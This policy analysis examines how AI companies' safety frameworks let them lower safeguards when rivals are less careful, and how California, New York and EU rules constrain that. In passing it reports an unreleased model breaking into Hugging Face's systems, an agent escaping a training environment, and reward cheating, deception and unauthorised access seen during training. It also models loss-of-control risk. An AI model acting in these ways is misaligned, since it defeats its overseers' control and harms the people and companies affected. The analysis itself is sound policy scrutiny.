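The condition on overall risk is much harder. Suppose 200 people would try to misuse such a model, and only 20 of them are able to run the free one. Dropping the identity check would make a dangerous model more accessible to the other 180, so the overall risk could rise a good deal even though the rival's model is already out. But if a website offers the free model to everyone without refusals, dropping the check might add almost no risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, so OpenAI would have to estimate them, and outsiders could check the estimate only if OpenAI published its reasoning.

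OpenAI can make the public acknowledgement in a single blog post, and anyone can check whether it has done so. The clause sets no deadline, though the wording "we are making the adjustment" suggests that the acknowledgement should come at the time of the change.

Finally, OpenAI has to stay more protective than a rival with no working protection, which almost any filter would achieve. To show that it meets this condition, OpenAI could publish some of the metrics that the framework suggests for safeguards, such as how much effort hired attackers need to get past them, how many accounts a banned user can open undetected, and how fast the company fixes a known jailbreak. Outsiders could test the refusals themselves but would have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well its monitoring works.

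Nearly everything therefore depends on the estimate of overall risk, which the company that wants to drop the check makes for itself.

A rival's model would be harder to assess if it were available only online. Its refusals might hide what it can do from OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI couldn't see how often the rival catches and bans dangerous users. For an unreleased model, OpenAI would depend on leaks or the rival's disclosures. If OpenAI takes the word "rigorously" seriously, the clause will be easiest to invoke in response to developers who publish their weights.

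OpenAI could also drop the identity check when it releases its next model, without invoking section 4.3. The Safety Advisory Group would count the free model as part of the baseline and might find refusals and monitoring sufficient. OpenAI wouldn't have to announce an adjustment, though a careful reader might notice the change by comparing the two models' safety reports. The framework doesn't explain how the two sections relate. Section 4.3 is more specific, so it arguably ought to govern any reduction OpenAI makes because of a rival, but OpenAI interprets its own framework.

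### Astra and the promised revision

OpenAI appears never to have announced an adjustment under section 4.3. Given section 4.2, the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that rivals' models haven't affected its decisions.

In the most important case so far, OpenAI added safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI's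 largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that bears this burden while a competitor doesn't has an obvious reason to want relief, which makes it more notable that OpenAI apparently didn't ask for any.

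The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the promised rewrite, and it does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's current protections from research to release but is not a new edition of the framework.

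OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that it had specified stricter controls by the time it continued work on Astra, and that the framework doesn't oblige it to publish the standard first. But in that case, the company decided what its strictest requirement meant while that requirement was already delaying a product. The rewrite could tighten section 4.3, remove it or leave it as it is.

### Is a written exception better than none?

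The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful for companies to publish their thinking, but worried that they might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them.

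Marcus's prediction looks too strong after August, when OpenAI delayed valuable work for the sake of security. But the delays followed an embarrassing breach, in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The delays don't show what OpenAI would do if nothing had gone wrong and a careless rival were taking its customers.

The best defence of the clause is that a company under that kind of pressure will find a way to bend its rules, and it is better for everyone to know the conditions in advance. Without section 4.3, OpenAI could amend the framework or quietly decide that fewer safeguards were enough. The section requires the company to admit publicly that it is lowering its requirements, which amounts to accusing a competitor of recklessness. The competitor would probably contest the accusation, and journalists and regulators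 would ask questions. A developer that doesn't want to be OpenAI's excuse for lowering its requirements also has a small extra reason to protect its own models.

I find this persuasive as far as section 4.3 goes. The condition on staying more protective is a better limit than anything in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no minimum. But it still allows a gradual decline, because if several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one.

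But the defence works only if the written exception replaces the quiet one, and OpenAI kept both. A company that can get the same result under section 4.2 has little reason to accept the embarrassment of using section 4.3. OpenAI could fix this in the rewrite by requiring a public notice whenever a rival's model affects its judgement of what is sufficient, whichever section it relies on.

### The 2026 calls to slow down together

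A competitor clause matters only while rivals can advance without safeguards. In 2026, people at several leading developers began arguing for common rules to prevent this. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) traces these calls to July, when 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed one. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's chief executive published his essay on pacing the frontier.

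The White House brought six AI companies together on 29 September to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which falls well short of an agreement to slow down.

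OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific suggestion on 22 November. Developers would adopt common limits on their models' measured capabilities, and would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. This would be a conditional pause with no fixed length.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

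The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. It said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

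An agreement of this sort would hold every developer to the same limit, whereas under section 4.3 the least careful developer can lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards. A rival that kept to the agreement would also be less likely to trigger the clause.

As Constantin points out, however, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening offer, but the current text doesn't seem to stop anybody from doing anything. It also doesn't cover what the other developers may do if one breaks the agreement. Section 4.3, which is still in force, might already let OpenAI respond by lowering its own safeguards.

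### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

A common limit needs a common measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4.

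Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in this way, and that later training mainly puts it to use. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed this and called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would barely have constrained the company until late 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that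 it had only a small amount of suitable test text.

Mowshowitz also warns that the scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and what data it uses, so a score of 4 at one company may not equal a 4 at another. That would make it hard to prove that a rival had crossed a limit. Even comparable scores wouldn't show whether a rival's model could help make a pathogen, so OpenAI would still need separate tests to invoke section 4.3.

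Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The third drawback should particularly worry OpenAI, which in August listed cheating to obtain rewards, deception and unauthorised access among the behaviours it was trying to train out of its models during reinforcement learning.

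Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, at the same perplexity, reasoning models with published weights still improved on a broad index of benchmarks about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models did overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and developers under a cap would have good reason to put more effort into the training that perplexity doesn't measure.

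## Risk measured against rivals' models: Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI's clause on rivals requires the company to announce when it lowers its safeguards. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no separate clause for rivals. Instead, they compare a model with those already available when they measure how dangerous it is, or when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a careless rival's release makes one of these four companies' models look less dangerous, that company may be able to release the model with weaker safeguards without invoking an exception.

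In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen published frameworks. At least six, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, so it depends heavily on the baseline chosen. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 25 with a rival's chatbot and 27 with a company's new model. The new model adds 22 successes compared with the search engine, but only 2 compared with the chatbot. A company that uses the chatbot as its baseline could conclude that its model is almost harmless, although the model helps novices slightly more than the chatbot does.

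### Google: from "may depend" to adjustable security

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no comparison with rivals. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. This condition was very loose because it didn't require any rival to have a dangerous model. Google removed the line in September 2025.

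Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April, contains narrower comparisons. When a model reaches a level at which people could misuse it for severe harm, Google must judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough for release. It may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

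Google recommends a level of security against theft for each capability threshold, but it can accept a lower one if, for example, its existing protection matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models. It may also adjust the recommended level itself if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Google has not adopted the conditions in OpenAI's clause, so it doesn't have to rigorously confirm that the rival is careless, stay more protective than the rival, or announce that the comparison affected its decision. On security, Google may only need to match other developers.

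Google measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't easily change whether a Google model counts as dangerous. Google also doesn't list rivals among the factors for judging deployment safeguards on models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. It may still compare its security for those models with that of other developers. For a model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends security in line with the second-highest of RAND's five levels, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

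*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, welcomes two changes in the April version. Google recommended stronger security for models that could be misused, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, and introduced thresholds for harm that is significant but not yet severe. The post criticises the new governance section for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore can't tell who decides how much weight to give a rival's model.

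### Meta's "uniquely enable" test and its replacement

Meta's earlier framework based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a sequence of events that could end in catastrophe. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

This test fails when two companies have equally dangerous models. If either model could help a group make a weapon, neither is uniquely enabling, because the group could use the other. Each company could then cite the other's model to justify releasing its own. The framework also covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing models, so a Meta model that caught up with a dangerous rival could have fallen outside it.

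Meta fixed most of this in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it, and two models can both meet that test. The framework also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not it is ahead of its rivals. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version more rigorous, which is a fair description of its thresholds.

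Meta has changed its prescribed response to models that cross its risk thresholds. The response changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. The safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate or lower before release, but Meta now has to secure a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". What is practicable for a business depends partly on how much its competitors spend.

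The old phrase "uniquely enable" also remains in one place. Releasing a model, as opposed to developing it further, can make it critical only if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

Rivals' models could still affect Meta's measurements. Its threat scenarios for hacking compare an attack's cost or duration with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But its glossary describes uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people, as using a control group that may have access to existing AI models. If that group used a rival's chatbot, Meta's model could look much less helpful than it would in a comparison without frontier AI. The framework doesn't resolve this inconsistency.

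Meta also chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', to help it anticipate risks. It plans to publish their test results alongside its own, which would let readers check at least some of its comparisons.

### Microsoft and Amazon: uplift over existing tools

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's compliance document, rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. In setting the rating, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools and information, including models with published weights.

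Published weights are a better baseline than most, because their developer can't effectively recall them. But Microsoft compares its models with whatever is available at the time, so the same model could get a lower risk rating next year if somebody publishes a dangerous model before then.

When Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks, but it is still working out how to test for them. It also slightly changed the passage on comparisons. In 2025, it wrote that factors outside the model inform the rating, and it now writes that they "may also inform" it, which seems to leave Microsoft more choice.

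Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from February 2025, and no later version appears to be public. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for weapons if it gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and that uplift is enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The threshold for hacking uses the same comparison with existing research and tools. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but the wording could also include a rival's chatbot. The threshold for automated AI research doesn't include this comparison.

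The free model in the OpenAI example can guide a novice through making a known pathogen and no longer refuses harmful requests. Suppose Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are about to release models of similar ability.

- **Google's** model still reaches the capability threshold, but Google could decide that weaker filters are enough because its release adds little risk.
- **Meta's** model can still contribute substantially to an attack, so Meta needs safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, the model would no longer have been uniquely enabling.
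- **Microsoft** could rate its model medium instead of high, in which case the framework would not require the further review and safeguards that a high rating triggers.
- **Amazon** could decide that its model adds nothing material to an existing tool and therefore hasn't crossed the threshold.

If Google, Microsoft or Amazon lowered its safeguards because of another developer's model, it would still be following its framework and would not have to announce the reason. Microsoft and Amazon would publish information about their test results, and a careful reader might find the comparison there. But nobody could count how often a rival's model had changed the decision. The companies can make these comparisons in every assessment, so they are closer to a permanent route to lower safeguards than OpenAI's clause is, at least in design.

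### What a company would have to know

All these provisions rest on the argument that matching a less careful rival leaves total risk about the same. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument in their competitor clauses. If a terrorist can already get everything he needs from one model without safeguards, safeguards on a second model seem to protect nobody.

Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, and they generally support measuring marginal risk, which is easier than estimating the total chance of a rare catastrophe. But they object to using competitors as the baseline. European transport regulators also compare risks, but their principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had more passenger deaths.

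The closest parallel they offer is biological research, where one more laboratory working with a common virus may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict outside supervision, whereas AI developers mostly judge for themselves how much risk they add.

To measure risk against a rival's model properly, a company would first have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 while it was still determining whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, be based on different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. Developers have occasionally collaborated on evaluations, which helps, but a careless developer may be less willing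 to take part.

The company would then have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some protections secret, and a few can't be detected by chatting with the model, such as measures taken before its release. Two developers can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

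Mistakes at these two stages are especially dangerous when they favour release. A company that overestimates a rival model's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards may weaken its own safeguards without good reason. The opposite mistakes lead the company to keep protections it could have dropped, which costs money but endangers nobody. Competitive pressure makes the dangerous mistakes more likely because they let the company release its product.

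Even with perfect information about the rival, the company would have to show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm.

### When an attacker already has another model

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for total risk to stay the same. They consider two of them questionable and the third unlikely.

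- **Attackers know about the rival's model.** Many people know only the most famous chatbots. An attacker who has never heard of the unguarded model may try a well-known one, get refused and give up. If the famous model's developer drops its refusals, he succeeds.
- **They can switch to it easily.** Changing from one website to another is simple. Running a large model from published weights can require expensive hardware and some technical skill.
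- **They gain nothing from using both.** One model might be better at planning an attack and another at solving laboratory problems. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2024 on how attackers can combine models that are each safe alone. A second unguarded model could then add a good deal of risk even if the two are about equally capable overall.

The argument works best when the unguarded model is well known, free, easy to use and at least as good at every step of the attack. Some models may come close, but a company can't assume that a model meets all these conditions just because its weights are online.

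Some safeguards also do more than refuse requests. A company that monitors its service and bans or reports dangerous users may catch an attacker who tries its model before moving on to a rival's. Monitoring is therefore useful even when the rival's model is freely available, and the company loses this benefit if it cuts monitoring to match the rival's safeguards.

### Accidents and loss of control

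Accidents don't depend on an attacker choosing between models, so the number of people exposed matters more. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot with 10 million users gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 of them, or about 100 people. If another company with 90 million users copies those weak protections, about 900 of its users will also get such advice, bringing the total to about 1,000.

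This example weakens the general argument more than it weakens the frameworks, because most frameworks deal only with catastrophes and leave ordinary medical advice to other policies. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, is a better test because Google, Meta and Microsoft all include some form of it in their frameworks.

Suppose each poorly protected model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control in a given period, independently of the others. With *n* such models, the probability of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

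| Poorly protected models | Chance of at least one loss of control | Percentage points added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 9.56% | 0.91 |

A fifth careless developer adds almost as much risk as the first. It can't honestly defend releasing its model by pointing to the other four, because their models don't make its own any less likely to escape.

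With the same numbers, one careful company could reduce the total risk by more than a sixth, even if nobody else improved anything. If good safeguards cut the fifth model's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall from 4.90 to 4.04 per cent.

The risks probably wouldn't be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and one hidden flaw might affect several models. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than in the table, but several models might fail together. Escaped models could also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. Nobody knows the probability for even one model, so the table shows only how such risks combine.

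Google leaves out the comparison with rivals when judging deployment safeguards on models that automate AI research, and Amazon leaves it out of its threshold for automated research. Neither company explains why, but the omissions are sensible. The comparison is hardest to defend here because such a model could be dangerous inside the company that developed it, whatever other companies sell.

### How small increases add up

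A company that compares itself with rivals usually also has to decide how much extra risk is negligible, although several small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's 2024 footnote relied on the increase being small.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 2 per cent. Six companies each loosen one safeguard a year, and each change raises the current risk by a twentieth. The first change takes the risk from 2 to 2.1 per cent, which a company could reasonably call small. After one year the risk is about 2.7 per cent. After three years it is 4.8 per cent, more than double the starting level, although each change raised it by only a twentieth.

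Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Each company compares current risk with a recent level that already includes other companies' changes. A fixed baseline would reveal the total change. Google's comparison with a world without generative AI has this advantage, but Microsoft's comparison with currently available tools does not. Even with a fixed baseline, somebody would have to add up the changes across the industry, and no company is responsible for doing so.

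Safeguards could also collapse suddenly. If one developer abandons them, every company that compares itself with rivals has grounds to lower its own, and companies that keep their safeguards may lose customers. In this race to the bottom, the least responsible developer effectively sets the standard for the rest. Some of the frameworks could make the race hard to see. Meta says it considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. If Meta published the weights of a fairly dangerous model because of its benefits, Microsoft could include that model in its baseline, and Google could cite it as evidence that its own release added little risk.

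Both scenarios are predictions. No company appears to have announced that it weakened a safeguard because of a rival, but most of the frameworks don't require an announcement.

### The case against holding back alone

A developer could accept these objections and still argue that holding back alone would protect nobody. Anthropic gave a version of this argument as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause, saying that less careful companies would set the pace while it lost influence. Customers might also move to a careless rival during a delay, and more people would then use the less safe product.

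This argument is serious, and greed isn't the only reason to want to stay at the frontier. Safeguards take time and money, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding competitive disadvantage is a plausible motive, although none of the frameworks they examined states it explicitly. The argument is strongest for expensive security against states. A government that wants a powerful model will probably steal it from whichever developer is least protected, so excellent security at one company may only shift the theft to another. Google similarly writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide them.

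The argument for relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them is much weaker for loss of control, where one developer's restraint removes that developer's share of the risk. For misuse, the argument's strength depends on how easily people switch between models. If customers would leave within weeks, many attackers could probably switch too, so it is more plausible that restraint would hurt the developer's business and fail to prevent misuse. If people tend to stay with the product they know, a careful company loses less business by delaying, and its safeguards protect more people.

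Restraint may also make later regulations easier for a company to meet and give it a reputation for safety that attracts customers and staff. Lowering safeguards carries legal risks, because a company that once protected against a danger can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the legal risk with the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented his illness, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A developer that defends its release by pointing to similar models might likewise be held liable, though nobody has done a full legal analysis.

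### Weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. Some had made such pledges conditional on competitors. Reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

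The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

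These grades depend heavily on judgement. The institute campaigns on extreme risks, and it acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. But readers can check much of the finding on pauses without relying on the grades. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February, and Meta's change log lists the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". For misuse, Google now requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so it may continue developing a dangerous model without them if it considers the security adequate.

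The evidence predates OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's training delay in the autumn. Those decisions don't contradict the finding, which is about what the companies have committed to.

The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind spoke in favour of being able to slow down or pause, but made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. None of the companies offered to stop before the others.

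The index doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon promises not to release a model that has crossed one of its thresholds until it has appropriate safeguards. Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, whatever its competitors do. But Microsoft may consider other developers' open models when it decides how dangerous its own model is, so a rival's release could make Microsoft's model seem less dangerous and keep the promise to pause from applying.

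## When safety frameworks gain legal force: California, New York and the EU code of practice

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before then, a developer that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now it may also be breaking state law, although developers still write their own frameworks and can change them.

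### What SB 53 requires

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must have a framework if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have to publish only basic information when they release a frontier model.

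SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how strong the corresponding safeguards must be.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. As in the FRONTIER Act, a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source of dangerous information, but a developer can still write a framework that takes rivals into account in choosing safeguards.

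Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover the breach itself, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still be penalized for not following it.

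SB 53 has no emergency exception, and no official can waive the duty to comply. However, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exemption could matter if a developer's framework forbids something that a military contract for "any lawful use" requires.

### Rewriting the framework

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

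Suppose a company's framework requires customers to prove their identity before asking about advanced virology. The company deletes the requirement on 1 March, releases a model without the check on 2 March, and publishes the new text with its reasons on 31 March. The attorney general could object if the company published nothing or misled the public, but SB 53 gives him no power to restore the check. Readers might notice the change before 31 March, because when the company releases the model it must summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework.

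In effect, this is an urgency clause without the urgency. The company acts first and explains later, and nobody has to accept the explanation.

The duty to explain changes is still useful. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI and Google had both weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. Between February and August, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google replaced the names of the three internal councils involved in its decisions with "appropriate governance function". SB 53 would now require a developer it covers to explain such changes if they were material.

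Employees who work on catastrophic risk can also report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. This may matter more than the published documents, since outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ran the tests it promised.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York came close to enacting a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature approved in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided that ban by changing its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban.

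From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain material changes, much as California does. The law doesn't prevent a developer from lowering its standard. New York is tougher than California in other respects. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

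Congress could still override both laws. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the White House recommended that it do so in March 2026, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale attacks and loss of control. They can demonstrate compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

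Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory defines levels of risk in advance and decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must fix the problem before proceeding. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. These duties apply to development and use as well as release, and the code has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

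A signatory to the EU code still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but it must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The AI Office therefore sees more than California's attorney general normally would, and its staff can question the signatory's reasoning.

The code allows two kinds of comparison with other models. The first reduces what a signatory must do for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, the signatory can do without independent outside evaluators. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, and the signatory must know enough about how it works. The new model must not score higher on relevant tests of dangerous ability or differ in ways likely to increase the risk. A careless rival's model would make a poor reference because the signatory would need evidence that it was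 safe.

Under the second comparison, a signatory doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

The code has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't clearly rule out the comparison. Signatories are supposed to gather information beyond their own tests, which can include market analyses of other models' capabilities. A company could use that information to argue that its model adds little to the danger and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. The code doesn't settle whether the AI Office should accept this argument.

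| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the code's requirements and under the AI Office's supervision |
| After a material change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days |
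| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

### One framework for the law, another for everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to these laws by writing a second document. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as the framework SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework the EU code requires. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause on rivals, continues alongside it.

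The newer document has no such clause, and its rule on remaining risk is firmer than the clause on rivals. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless further measures bring the risk down to that level. It must document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion.

But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", which may draw on market analyses and insights from other deployed models. Suppose a rival publishes a free model that helps novices make a known pathogen, and OpenAI wants to drop the identity check on its own model. OpenAI's model would stay in the second of three risk tiers, because that tier is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI could still decide that the rival's model has made the check less useful and that the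 remaining risk is acceptable without it. It wouldn't have to amend the document, so the 30-day rule wouldn't apply. In the EU, it would have to update its report to the AI Office if the change materially undermined its earlier reasoning, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it had.

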